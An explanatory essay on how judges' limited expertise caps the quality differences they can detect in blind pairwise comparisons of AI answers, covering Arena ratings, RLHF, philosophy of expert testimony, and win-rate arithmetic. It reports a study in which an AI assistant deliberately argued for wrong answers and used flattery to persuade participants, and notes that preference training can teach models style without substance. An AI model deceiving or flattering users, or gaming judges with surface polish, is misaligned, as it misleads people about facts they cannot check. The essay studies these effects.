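# How a judge's expertise limits the improvements they can see in AI answers

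## Blind comparisons and the people who judge them

In a blind pairwise comparison, a judge reads two answers to the same question, without knowing which system produced which, and picks the better one. Researchers and AI companies use these tests to rank language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, on questions that have no single short correct answer. The judge can be a member of the public, a paid rater, a professional or another AI system. Many questions people ask these models concern medicine, law or science, where both answers may draw on knowledge the judge lacks. The result then depends partly on how much of the difference between the answers the judge can see.

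Suppose a person with pancreatic cancer asks two models what to eat. The first answer is to avoid high-fat foods. The second is that no food is off limits, and that a patient who has lost weight should eat more fat and take more of the enzyme capsules that help digest it. A specialist dietitian would choose the second answer, but a lay judge, someone without professional training in the subject, may well choose the first because they have probably heard for years that fatty food is unhealthy.

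The two judges are hypothetical, but one of Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results, did give the low-fat advice, according to the Guardian's *Alarm at false health advice on Google AI* (2026). Pancreatic Cancer UK's *What diet should I eat with pancreatic cancer?* gives the opposite advice. The reason, according to Dorothy House's hospice leaflet *Pancreatic cancer nutrition* (2026), is that poor digestion already makes these patients lose weight. Search Engine Journal reports that Anna Jewell of Pancreatic Cancer UK called the summary's advice "completely incorrect", and InsideHook quotes her warning that a patient who followed it might take in too few calories to tolerate chemotherapy or surgery. Google disputes the Guardian's investigation and attributes many of its examples to incomplete screenshots, Search Engine Journal also reports.

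The low-fat answer shows no obvious sign of its error, and errors like it are fairly common. For 2,065 health questions, physicians had named in advance a specific inaccurate or harmful claim that a good answer should avoid, such as a recommendation to check blood levels every two weeks for a drug that can become toxic within days. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) found that 22.2% of AI Overviews on those questions made at least one such claim, although 93.4% of the Overviews in the study passed a general check for factual errors. Missing content accounted for 89% of the accuracy points that the Overviews lost. Omissions are probably even harder for a lay judge to notice than false claims, because the judge has to know what should have been there.

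### How a comparison works

The best-known public example is Chatbot Arena, a free website renamed Arena in January 2026. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) describe the procedure in *Chatbot Arena*. A user types any question, and the site shows answers from two models side by side under anonymous labels. The user votes for one answer, presses "tie" or "both are bad", or keeps chatting until a winner emerges. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. Chiang and colleagues chose pairs over marks out of ten because thousands of strangers would never apply one marking scheme consistently, but each can say which of two answers they prefer. They counted about 240,000 votes by January 2024. Local AI Master (2026), an independent guide, puts the total at over 6.8 million by June 2026, and Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records new models joining the rankings in October.

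Blinding keeps a model's reputation from influencing the vote, and Arena also filters out conversations that contain a model or company name. But judges can still see an answer's style, and they form beliefs from it. In *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians* (2025), five physicians read pairs of diagnostic discussions, one by a human doctor and one by an AI system called CaBot. They identified the source correctly in only 16 of 62 trials, well below chance. One physician attributed "AI speech patterns" to the human's text. The blinding held in the sense that the physicians couldn't reliably tell who wrote what, but they were clearly reacting to something in the prose.

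Arena's judges are its users, whom Chiang and colleagues expect to be mostly hobbyists and researchers. Companies and academics also recruit raters, usually for pay, and screen out the careless ones. For specialist work they turn to expert judges, people with professional training or research experience in the subject. To evaluate an AI assistant for clinicians in Kenya, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) used 108 physicians, whom OpenAI had selected. They rated records of patient visits without knowing whether the clinician had had the assistant, and they had to list the specific errors they found. (These were scores for single records. Much of the evidence on judges comes from ratings of this kind, and a researcher can compare the average scores of two systems in much the same way as a win count.)

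Expertise also depends on the question. A computer scientist is an expert judge of some computer science questions and close to a lay judge of others. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) accounted for this by using three settings. Annotators received random questions in the first and questions near their field in the second. In the third, each expert judged answers to questions they had written themselves, which was meant to reduce judgments based on a report's surface features.

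An AI judge, a language model that grades or compares answers, costs far less than a physician and doesn't get tired. How closely it agrees with experts depends on the task. *What Users Cannot See* (2026) tested two AI judges on emotional-support replies and measured agreement with kappa, a statistic on which 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. The AI judges scored between 0.63 and 0.72 against the average of two experts' ratings. The experts scored between 0.40 and 0.80 against each other, depending on which quality of the reply they were rating. Averaging the experts' ratings reduces the effect of their individual quirks, so these figures don't show that the AI judges were better than the experts.

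### From votes to a rating

The simplest summary of many votes is the win rate, the share of comparisons that a model wins, with each tie counting as half a win. If model A wins 50 comparisons against model B, loses 30 and ties 20, its win rate is 60%. The preference margin is the win rate minus 50%, or 10 percentage points in this example. A margin of zero means the judges showed no overall preference.

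A win rate means little without the name of the opponent, since any decent model will beat a very poor one. Arena therefore fits a rating to each model, using a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The fitting procedure looks for the set of ratings that best reproduces all the observed votes at once. On the scale familiar from chess, the rating gap between two models translates into a prediction:

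expected win rate = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400))

A gap of 100 points corresponds to a win rate of about 64%, a gap of 200 to about 76%, and a gap of 400 to about 91%. Only gaps matter, so adding 1,000 points to every rating would not change the predicted win rates. If A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 100, the formula predicts that A will beat C about 76% of the time, even if no judge has compared the two. LMArena calculates its leaderboard ratings with its open-source code, *Arena-Rank*.

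A rating gap describes how often a group of people preferred one model's answers to another's, so a different group can produce a different gap between the same two models. The formula doesn't include whether the answers were correct or who judged them. When GPT-4-Turbo faced the weaker Llama-2-13b, Arena users gave it a win rate of 81.2%, while two Berkeley graduate students who fact-checked a sample of the answers gave it 89.4% and 86.9%. By the formula, those win rates correspond to leads of about 250, 370 and 330 points. The students had search engines and spent three to five minutes on each pair, so effort may explain as much of the difference as knowledge does.

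### The same judgments as training data

Developers also use these judgments to train the models themselves, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters compare pairs of a model's answers. The developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer a rater would pick, often with the same logistic formula that turns rating gaps into win rates. They then adjust the original model so that its answers earn higher scores from the reward model. In this basic method, no one tells the system which answers are true. If raters never notice a certain kind of error, their choices give the reward model no basis for penalising it. Public voting sites can also help developers improve models. LMArena states in its leaderboard policy that when it tests unreleased models, it shares conversation data with their makers for this purpose.

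People's preference judgments are noisy even when they require no specialist knowledge. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared pairs of personalised replies and said which they would rather receive. The researchers discarded 151 of 972 judgments for failed attention checks and similar faults. In a later session, participants repeated 75 comparisons and preferred the same reply in 68% of them. The rate was 73.9% when the original verdict had been "much better" and 58.6% when it had been "slightly better", which is not far from the 50% expected by chance.

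### Why a better answer can fail to win

**The judge cannot see the difference.** *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) compared answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to 30 medical questions from an online forum. Five physicians and ten laypeople rated the answers without being told which model wrote them. The physicians' scores differed clearly between models, with ChatGPT highest on accuracy and completeness and lowest on potential harm. The laypeople rated all three models favourably and about equally. The study was small, and the laypeople used different criteria from the physicians, scoring trustworthiness, ease of understanding and how easily they could act on the answer. They may have been right that the models were equally easy to follow. Still, equal scores for trustworthiness are what one would expect from readers who could not see the medical differences.

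Judging too leniently has the same effect as failing to notice an improvement. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) compared crowdworkers with experts on one set of supportive conversations. The crowdworkers found a strong expression of understanding in 50% of them, and the experts in 20%. A judge who already rates a weak reply as strong can't rate a stronger one much higher. In a pairwise test, such a judge will declare a tie or guess, and either way the win rate moves towards 50%.

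**The judge sees a difference but prefers the worse answer.** The layperson who prefers the low-fat diet has noticed that the two answers conflict, but has chosen between them using a rule of thumb that fails for this disease. Judges in this position often rely on surface cues such as length, fluency, layout or a confident tone, which anyone can see without knowing the subject. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, a systematic review, notes that AI answers tend to be longer than physicians' answers and that patients often appreciated the extra detail. Extra detail is a fair reason to prefer an answer when the detail is accurate, but accuracy is what a patient is least able to check.

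Both failures can occur in one set of votes. In a test for *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), eight annotators compared 96 pairs of conversations, each ending in an answer that an AI judge had scored for correctness. They marked 39 pairs as equally good, agreed with the AI judge's ranking on 41, and disagreed with it on 16. Without the ties, the answers with the higher correctness scores won 72% of the time; counting each tie as half a win lowers this to 63%. Some of the ties were surely real, and the AI judge was no doubt wrong in some of the 16 disagreements. But in general, differences that annotators don't see pull a win rate towards one half, and pairs they rank the wrong way round can push it below. Collecting more votes does not help, because it would only make the estimate of the same mistaken preference more precise.

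**A judge may see the difference but care more about something else.** In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026), readers who compared scientific texts with AI-polished versions tended to find the polished versions clearer and more exciting. They split on trustworthiness and authenticity, with some clearly favouring the human originals and others strongly preferring the AI versions, and more knowledge would not settle that disagreement. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) argues that disagreement among experts, too, can reflect real differences in how they interpret a task and should not automatically count as noise. A patient who fully understands two answers and picks the less complete one because it is easier to follow has made no error. Afolabi and colleagues found a hint of this tension. The ChatGPT answers that physicians rated as more accurate and complete were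 the ones laypeople found harder to understand.

Judges with limited expertise may miss a difference between two answers or prefer the worse one. The vote count alone cannot distinguish these errors from a difference in priorities, since a 50% win rate could mean that everyone is guessing or that half the public prefers accuracy and half prefers readability. One way to tell them apart is to give the judge the missing fact and ask again. The layperson who learns that pancreatic cancer patients need the calories will probably switch, while the reader who wanted a shorter answer will not. Repeating the comparison also helps distinguish guesses from firm but mistaken beliefs, because judges who are guessing will often change their votes.

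The claim to test is that once the difference between two models lies beyond the judge's knowledge, the progress people measure depends on the judge as well as on the model. The same should hold for the progress users notice, since a user who tries a new model and decides it is no better than the old one has made an informal comparison. In its strongest form, the claim implies a judge ceiling, the largest gap a given judge can ever detect, however good the better model becomes. The claim would fail if lay judges could reliably find the better answer by other means, and sometimes they can. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, a beginner, an advanced evaluator and an expert compared physicians' answers to drug-treatment questions with ChatGPT's. They disagreed considerably about which answers contained factual errors; the beginner found errors in 45.7% of ChatGPT's answers and the expert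 in 55.7%. Yet the beginner preferred the physician's answer in 69 of 70 cases and the expert in all 70. Both also rated the physicians' language more highly, so in that study the more accurate answers were also better written, and a judge could choose correctly without catching every mistake.

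## How people judge answers they could not have written

A judge who could not have written an answer can compare it with what they already know, check parts of it, go by how it reads, ask someone else, or act on it and see what happens. People had to make such judgments long before chatbots, such as when they hired a mechanic or listened to two doctors who disagreed. Philosophers and economists have worked out much of the theory.

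Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a novice can justifiably trust one of two experts who contradict each other. His novice has no opinions about the subject, or too little confidence in them to use them. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that such a person might still have:

- the arguments that each expert gives
- agreement from other experts
- appraisals of the two experts by third parties, including their credentials
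- signs of interest or bias
- the experts' past track records

A blind comparison withholds most of this, including each system's record and its maker's interests. The judge has only the two texts and whatever they can find out about the claims in them. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a later reply to Goldman, distinguishes between assessing the issue oneself and assessing the people who testify about it. A lay judge in a blind comparison has to do the first, which the paper describes as extremely unpromising for a novice because the experts' training gives them such an advantage.

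### Comparing an answer with what one knows

This works if the judge has correct, relevant beliefs. The layperson who preferred the low-fat diet for pancreatic cancer had a relevant belief, but it was wrong for that disease.

A judge's confidence is an unreliable sign of whether they are right. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), Jones, Wong and colleagues gave participants up to 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, such as whether the Earth would be smoother than a billiard ball if shrunk to the same size. Participants were wrong on 45% of the answers they gave with at least 90% confidence. The researchers deliberately chose questions that people find hard, so the figure would be lower for everyday matters.

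Seeing better work may not correct a judge's standards, because the judge may not recognise it as better. In *Unskilled and Unaware of It*, Kruger and Dunning (1999) tested people on humor, grammar and logic and found that the lowest-scoring quarter greatly overestimated their performance. They later asked the weakest and strongest performers on the grammar test to grade other participants' answers. According to the blog Oikofuge, the weak performers graded relatively badly and tended to keep their original opinion of their own tests after seeing the others.

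Much of this pattern of overestimation, now widely known as the Dunning–Kruger effect, would appear even if everyone guessed that they were a bit above average. The lowest scorers thought they had beaten 62% of test-takers, nearly the same as the highest scorers' estimate of 68% (Fortune, 2023). But the average member of the bottom quarter beats only 12.5% of people by definition, so an estimate of 62% is far too high, while the same estimate from a top scorer can only be too low.

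This criticism doesn't apply to the grading result, which concerns how accurately people marked someone else's test. It partly applies to the second result, because participants were again estimating their own standing. Still, the weak performers had the most room to lower their estimates, so arithmetic alone doesn't explain why they kept them. The choice of subject is a more serious limitation. Spotting a grammatical mistake takes the same knowledge as avoiding one, so poor grammarians were likely to be poor judges of grammar. In other subjects, people can have one skill without the other.

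### Checking an answer

A judge who can't assess a whole answer may still be able to check parts of it by running the code, redoing a sum or looking up a source. These checks work on what Goldman calls exoteric statements, whose truth a novice can establish from their present position. An expert's argument usually depends heavily on esoteric statements, whose truth the novice can't establish, and a novice also has trouble telling how strongly the evidence supports the conclusion. A patient can confirm that the figure a chatbot quotes appears in the trial it cites, but may not know whether the people in the trial resembled them. Checking each stated claim also doesn't reveal what the answer left out, and omissions were the main weakness of the AI Overviews on health questions.

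Even so, checking an answer is often easier than producing one, and this is the strongest reason to doubt that a judge's ignorance matters much. Few people can quickly find two prime numbers that multiply to 8,051, but anyone who can multiply can confirm that 83 and 97 do. Someone who has never programmed can tell whether the game they asked for runs. A second answer also helps, because the judge can look up any point on which the two contradict each other. A layperson who noticed that the two diet answers disagreed about fat could probably have found the charity's advice within minutes.

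Recognizing a good answer is easier when the judge can carry out a test that takes less work than producing the answer and covers most of what makes it good. The multiplication meets both conditions. Running a program covers less, since it shows only that the program works on the inputs the judge tried, and can miss a security hole or a rare crash. A mathematical proof is easier to follow than to discover, but only for a reader with enough training. With treatment advice, a legal strategy or a summary of disputed research, the judge's main worry may be that something important is missing. Ruling that out takes nearly as much knowledge as writing the answer, as it does with grammar.

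### Relying on surface cues

Judges who can't check an answer can still react to how it reads, and Goldman thinks these reactions sometimes rest on real evidence. If one expert rebuts every point the other makes, while the other leaves several points unanswered, a novice can't tell whether the rebuttals are sound but can reasonably treat the pattern as inconclusive evidence that the first expert knows more. Goldman puts much less weight on speed and smoothness, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can be polished without knowing more.

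In an ordinary blind comparison, neither answer is written in reply to the other, so the judge sees such an exchange only if researchers arrange a debate. Otherwise the judge is left mostly with polish, which nearly all current chatbots have. A surface cue is useful only while it accompanies quality, as it did in the drug-treatment study, where the physicians' answers were both more accurate and better written. Training a model on judges' preferences can weaken that connection, because the model may learn to produce the cue without the quality.

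Jones and colleagues measured how much persuasive prose adds to a bare false claim. Their third experiment used the question that each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence. Some participants discussed it for up to five minutes with an AI assistant that argued for the wrong answer. Others saw only a single line stating that the wrong answer was correct. The conversation changed 42% of participants' answers, and the single line changed 17%. Both groups received the same false claim, so the difference came from the assistant's explanations and manner.

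The researchers also had a language model label the tactics in 3,563 conversations from all four of their experiments. When the assistant's opening message contained flattery, the odds of success were about 2.5 times as high, after accounting for features of the participant's first message. The researchers did not assign flattery at random, so it may not have caused the success. But it is a clear example of a feature that anyone can notice and that has no bearing on whether an answer is right.

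The assistant was more persuasive when it argued for true answers, but mainly with people who already knew something. When participants were 50% confident in their initial answer, the assistant was about as likely to talk them into a false answer as a true one. At 90% confidence, true answers had an advantage of about 17 percentage points, almost entirely because people who were confident and correct resisted the false ones. People probably ask chatbots mostly about things they are less sure of.

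### Asking other people

A judge can take the answer to a doctor, post it on a forum or put the question to another chatbot. Each additional opinion seems to add support, but Goldman shows that it does so only under a particular condition. Let H be the claim in question, and suppose that adviser X believes it. The judge should multiply the odds on H by

P(X believes H | H is true) / P(X believes H | H is false)

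If a second adviser, Y, believes it too, the judge should multiply again by

P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is true) / P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is false)

If X believes claims of this kind 80% of the time when they are true and 20% of the time when they are false, the first ratio is 4, which moves a judge from even odds to a probability of 80%. If Y is equally reliable and reaches the same view independently, the second ratio is also 4 and the probability rises to about 94%. If Y simply repeats X's belief, the second ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 80%. The same is true if Y only sometimes goes along with X, as long as Y is just as likely to do so when X is wrong as when X is right.

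Agreement is therefore stronger evidence when the second adviser reached the conclusion independently, for example through a separate experiment, or critically examined the first adviser's reasons. A second chatbot may have done neither. Developers train many models on overlapping text, and two models that have learned the same popular misconception will agree about it.

Goldman also treats credentials as a form of agreement, because established experts award them to people who have mastered what those experts consider fundamental. An expert's interests are often easier for a novice to discover. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. But when a whole field shares a bias, asking more of its members won't reveal it.

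### Waiting for consequences

Goldman suggests that past track records may be the novice's best evidence. Almost nobody can work out today whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on a given date in 2130, but anyone there on the day will know. The statement will have changed from esoteric to exoteric, meaning that novices can check it themselves and give credit to whoever predicted correctly. Similarly, a person who knows nothing about air conditioning can see that a unit works again after a technician's visit. If one technician manages this repeatedly, luck is an unlikely explanation because there are so many possible faults and remedies. The novice can then extend some trust to the people that technician trains or recommends.

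The method requires an outcome that the judge can observe and attribute to the advice. Goldman includes this requirement in his description of repairs, where the treated system has to recover faster than untreated ones. But a person with one broken machine or one illness often has no untreated case for comparison.

Economists call goods whose quality the buyer can't judge even after use "credence goods". Darby and Karni (1973) added this category to the classification of goods in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter describe the other three categories in *The Economics of Credence Goods*. Buyers already know the qualities of an ordinary good, such as petrol. They must inspect a search good, such as clothing, before they buy it, and they learn the quality of an experience good, such as wine, by consuming it. The standard example of a credence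 good is a car repair, after which the car runs but the owner can't tell whether it needed the new part. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006) observe in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* that the customer may still worry after the repair is done and paid for.

A chatbot's answers can fall into any of these categories. A user who asks for a recipe can tell whether it was good after eating the dish. Dietary advice for pancreatic cancer is much closer to a credence good. A patient who follows the low-fat advice and keeps losing weight can't easily tell whether the diet, the disease or the treatment is responsible, and so may never learn that the other answer was better.

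### Whether users learn which assistant to trust

Jones and colleagues tested whether using the same chatbot repeatedly gives people a track record to judge it by. After answering the initial questions, each participant discussed five of them with an assistant, for up to five minutes each, and then answered again. On the first four, the assistant argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. On the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers recorded how often it changed people's minds. Some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, and others received no feedback.

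The first two experiments had 123 and 128 participants after exclusions, and the fifth question was one on which the participant had low confidence. The third had 420, some of whom saw only the one-line statements described earlier, and used the question that each participant had most confidently answered correctly. These are the success rates on the fifth question for the groups that held conversations:

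| Experiment | Confidence in initial answer | Feedback | Assistant right four times | Assistant wrong four times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Low | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| 2 | Low | No | 90% | 89% |
| 3 | High | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| 3 | High | No | 38% | 48% |

With feedback, participants relied much less on an assistant that had misled them, though in the first experiment it still persuaded most of them. Without feedback, its record made no detectable difference (the gap between 38% and 48% was not statistically significant). Trust also started high. In a fourth experiment comparing GPT-5 with human advisers, GPT-5 persuaded 83% of the participants who disagreed with it on the first question, while the human advisers persuaded 50%.

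Participants without feedback noticed some of the errors. In the second experiment, they estimated that the consistently wrong assistant had made more mistakes than the consistently right one, yet they followed both equally often. In the third, they resisted false arguments more than true ones during the first four conversations, but this didn't make them warier in the fifth. They may have been sure enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the assistant was unreliable.

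The design made it unusually hard for participants to learn how reliable the assistant was. In the first two experiments, each participant had been wrong about exactly half of the first four questions, and the assistant disagreed with them on half, so their prior beliefs gave them no way to tell. A user whose confident beliefs are mostly correct could learn more. Participants also had no financial reason to be accurate, and they heard from one assistant at a time, whereas a judge in a pairwise test can compare two answers.

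People who rated themselves as more experienced in physics, logic or probability answered more questions correctly at the start, but the assistant persuaded them about as easily as it persuaded others. Only 3% of the ratings were "advanced", so this is weak evidence about specialists. People who said they enjoyed effortful thinking were somewhat harder to persuade.

### How users test models on their own prompts

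Many users would rather test a model themselves than rely on published scores. In *From Feelings to Metrics*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026) surveyed 51 volunteers about this practice, known as vibe-testing. Nearly all were AI specialists or other technical people, and 92% used AI tools daily. Most (82%) had vibe-tested a model, most often by giving it tasks from their own work or comparing two models' outputs side by side. Asked how they judged the results, 92% chose correctness, 59% clarity and 41% fit with their way of working. The survey also found that 86% had come across a model that felt significantly different from what its benchmark scores suggested.

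The survey asked what people look for, and a person can look for correctness without being able to detect it. The programmers in this group were better able to detect it than most people, since they can run a model's code. The researchers also analysed 40 public comparisons from blogs, forums, news articles and video reviews. The reviewers differed in the tasks they set, the background they gave the model, and how much they cared about qualities such as tone, reading effort and trustworthiness.

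Itzhak and colleagues had a language model rewrite 200 programming problems to suit four imaginary users, from a beginner to an advanced programmer. AI judges then compared two models' answers from each user's point of view. Between GPT-5.1 and the smaller GPT-OSS-20B, the win rate for the beginner rose from 3% on the original problems to 77% on the personalised ones. Rewording the problems without personalising them raised it only to 6%. For the advanced programmer, personalising the problems lowered the win rate from 91% to 58%. An AI judge playing a beginner may not choose as a real beginner would, but the result shows that rewriting a question to suit the user can reverse which of two models is preferred.

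Users who test a model on their own work ask questions they are relatively well equipped to judge, but they tend to miss improvements in other fields. An accountant's favourite test prompts are unlikely to show that a new model has become better at organic chemistry, and if the accountant did ask a chemistry question, the old and new models' answers might both look fine.

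## How the judge's accuracy limits the measured gap

A simple model with invented numbers shows how much of a real improvement a fallible judge can detect. Suppose every answer is either right or wrong. A new AI model answers a share a of the questions correctly, and an old one answers a smaller share b correctly. When exactly one of the two answers is right, the judge picks it with probability q, the judge accuracy. When both are right or both are wrong, the judge flips a coin, which has the same effect as calling a tie. A judge with q = 1 never prefers a wrong answer to a right one, and a judge with q = 0.5 is guessing.

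Let x be the share of questions that only the new model gets right, and y the share that only the old model gets right. The new model wins a fraction q of the first group, a fraction 1 − q of the second, and half of the rest:

win rate = xq + y(1 − q) + (1 − x − y)/2 = 1/2 + (x − y)(q − 1/2)

Questions that both models get right add equally to a and b, so x − y is the same as a − b:

win rate = 1/2 + (a − b)(q − 1/2)

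The preference margin is therefore the real difference in accuracy multiplied by q − 1/2. It is half the real difference for a perfect judge (q = 1) and a tenth of it for a judge with q = 0.6.

The formula combines two published results. *Polyrating* (2024) gives the version for a perfect judge, in which the win rate is (1 + a − b)/2. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Calibration of Win Rate Estimation with LLM Evaluators*, show how an imperfect judge distorts a true win rate p:

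observed win rate = p·q₀ + (1 − p)(1 − q₁)

Here q₀ is the judge's accuracy when the first model's answer is better, and q₁ is the accuracy when the second model's answer is better. If q₀ and q₁ are equal, substituting the first result into the second gives the formula above. Gao and colleagues studied AI judges and took an average human expert's preference as the truth, but the same arithmetic applies when the judge is human and the truth is based on correctness.

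### A worked example

Suppose the new model is right 90% of the time and the old one 60%. If their mistakes are independent, the questions fall into the groups below. The last two columns show how much each group adds to the new model's win rate.

| Which answer is right | Share of questions | Judge with q = 1 | Judge with q = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the new model's | 36% | 36 | 21.6 |
| Only the old model's | 6% | 0 | 2.4 |
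| Both | 54% | 27 | 27 |
| Neither | 4% | 2 | 2 |
| New model's win rate | | 65% | 53% |

On the chess-style scale, a 65% win rate corresponds to a lead of about 108 points and a 53% win rate to about 21. Both judges saw the same answers, and the new model makes a quarter as many mistakes as the old one, but it looks like a minor update to the second judge.

Suppose the developer produces a perfect model, with a = 1. The win rate rises to 70% with the first judge, a lead of 147 points, and to 54% with the second, a lead of 28 points. The second result is the judge ceiling for that judge and this old model, because no model can be right more than 100% of the time. Against an old model that is always wrong, the ceiling equals q, so a judge with q = 0.6 can never give any model a win rate above 60%, or about 70 points. Using a chain of intermediate models to compare the always-wrong model with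 the perfect one doesn't raise the total much. If accuracy rises in ten equal steps, this judge gives each model a 51% win rate over the one before it, and the ten leads still add up to about 70 points.

### How many votes it takes to see the difference

A small margin is still detectable if enough people vote. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, gives a standard formula for the number of votes required. Near 50%, the observed win rate has a standard error of about 0.5/√n, where n is the number of independent votes. A common convention accepts a difference as real if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, a threshold that two equal models would cross only 5% of the time. For the test to succeed in 90% of attempts, the true margin d has to lie another 1.28 standard errors beyond the threshold. Solving for n gives

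n = (1.96 + 1.28)² / 4d² ≈ 2.63 / d²

The perfect judge's margin of 15 points requires about 117 votes. The weaker judge's margin of 3 points requires about 2,922, or 25 times as many, because the margin is one-fifth as large and the number of votes required is inversely proportional to the square of the margin.

Lee's formula counts only decisive votes. If judges could recognise and set aside every pair in which both answers were right or both were wrong, the perfect judge would need roughly 50 pairs and the weaker one roughly 1,200, which is still about 25 times as many. The weaker judge is unlikely to manage this, because a judge who often can't tell which answer is right will probably also struggle to tell when both are right.

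Suppose a researcher doesn't know q and collects 117 votes from people with q = 0.6. The test will detect the new model's lead only about 10% of the time. Otherwise, the researcher may report that the two models are equally good, even though one makes four times as many mistakes. Lee recommends calling such a comparison underpowered, meaning that it had too few votes to find the difference in question, and stating the smallest margin it could have detected. With 500 votes, that margin is about 7.3 points, which corresponds to a difference in accuracy of about 15 percentage points for a perfect judge and about 73 for the judge with q = 0.6.

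The problem is older than chatbots. *Searching for a higher power in the human evaluation of MT* (2022) found signs that most of the human comparisons of machine translation systems it examined were underpowered. But a larger sample won't help if q is exactly 0.5, because the margin is then zero for every pair of models. A tied vote is good evidence that two models are equally accurate only if there is separate evidence that the judges could have told them apart.

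Rating systems can add a bias nearly as large as the whole margin that the weaker judge produces. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) simulated tests of whether a new version of a model beats its predecessor. When all the votes compared the two versions directly, the typical error in the win rate fell from 4.8 percentage points with 100 votes to 0.9 with 3,000. When the new version instead faced unrelated models and the researchers inferred the win rate from its rating, the error fell only from 5.8 to 2.7 points. The usual rating formula mispredicts contests between closely related models, which creates a bias of about 2.5 points that more votes wouldn't remove. These figures come from a statistical model fitted to Arena's 2024 votes, so they depend on that model's assumptions.

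### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

If researchers know q, they can reverse the calculation. An observed win rate of 53% from a judge with q = 0.6 implies that a perfect judge would have given

1/2 + (0.53 − 0.5) / (2 × 0.6 − 1) = 65%

Dividing by 0.2 also multiplies the sampling error by five. With 117 votes, the observed 53% has a 95% margin of error of about 9 percentage points, which becomes 45 after the correction. The result would then be 65% plus or minus 45 points, a range so wide that it is almost useless. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) found that applying this classic correction to AI judges' verdicts also gave intervals so wide that they were largely uninformative. More elaborate methods that combined the AI judges' verdicts with some human labels gave moderately wide intervals that contained the true win rate.

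An error in q also changes the estimated win rate. If the judge's accuracy were really 55%, the same observed 53% would imply a true win rate of 80%. Researchers can measure q only on pairs for which they already know the better answer, so they need an expert or an answer key for at least part of the test. Gao and colleagues' method starts with a sample of such pairs and accounts for the uncertainty about q in the final estimate.

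### When the worse model writes more attractively

So far, the judge has responded only to correctness. Let s be the share of wins that the old model gains through its style, for example because its answers are longer or better laid out:

win rate = 1/2 + (a − b)(q − 1/2) − s

Suppose that style adds 4 percentage points to the old model's win rate with either judge. The perfect judge still prefers the new model, with a win rate of 61%. The judge with q = 0.6 now gives the new model a win rate of 49%, and so prefers the old model even though it makes four times as many mistakes. With this judge, even a new model that made no mistakes would only tie with the old one, at 50%. The new model in the example wins more than half the time only if the judge's accuracy is above about 63%.

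Style can influence even a judge who never prefers a wrong answer to a right one. On 58% of the questions, both answers are right or both are wrong, so the judge can choose between them on any basis, including style. If the judge chooses the old model's answer in 57% of these cases instead of half, the new model loses 4 points.

Four points is a plausible size for this effect. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) added style to the regression behind Chatbot Arena's ratings. The regression predicts each vote from the two models' ratings and from differences between the answers in length, headers, lists and bold text. Length had by far the largest coefficient, 0.249, so between two equally rated models, an answer whose relative length advantage is one standard deviation wins about 56% of the time. A model whose answers were consistently that much longer would gain 6 points, twice the weaker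 judge's margin in the example.

The effect differs between groups of voters. In *RSI Arena*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran blind votes on ten chatbots that AI agents had trained from the same base model, alongside NVIDIA's own version as a reference. They estimated a length coefficient of 0.169 in the first round of voting, which was too imprecise to rule out zero, and 0.394 in the second. List items had a clear positive effect in both rounds. In the first round, the longer answer won 72% of decisive votes. NVIDIA's version led the best of the ten by 21 rating points, the same lead that the weaker judge gives the new model in the example. After the researchers adjusted for length and formatting, the lead fell to one point.

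This adjustment, called style control, has two limitations. First, LMSYS warns that its analysis is observational and that longer answers may also be better, for instance when they work through a problem step by step. Removing the whole effect of length may therefore remove some real quality. Second, style control can at best remove s from the formula, and it doesn't change q. Perfect style control would bring the win rate measured by the weaker judge from 49% back to 53%, but the remaining 12-point gap to the perfect judge's 65% comes from errors the weaker judge can't see. Brevity and bad grammar are easy to see, and in *Style Over Substance* (2025), evaluators rated answers with factual errors more favourably than answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes.

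### What a crowd can and cannot fix

Asking more people is a natural remedy for unreliable judges. In a famous theorem, the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician and philosopher, showed that if voters choose independently between two options and each is right more than half the time, the probability that the majority is right approaches 1 as the number of voters grows. According to *Probabilistic Aspects of Voting, Intransitivity and Manipulation* (2020), he used this model to argue for including more people in decisions.

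Suppose 1,001 people vote independently on a pair of answers, exactly one of which is right. If each person has a 53% chance of choosing the right answer, about 531 will do so on average, with a standard deviation of about 16. A majority needs 501 votes, so the crowd will be right about 97% of the time. If each person has a 47% chance, the crowd will be right only about 3% of the time. So if slightly more than half the crowd holds the usual belief about fat, the crowd will almost always prefer the low-fat diet for pancreatic cancer. Voting cancels noise (slips that differ from person to person) but amplifies a shared error, which people make for the same reason on the same question.

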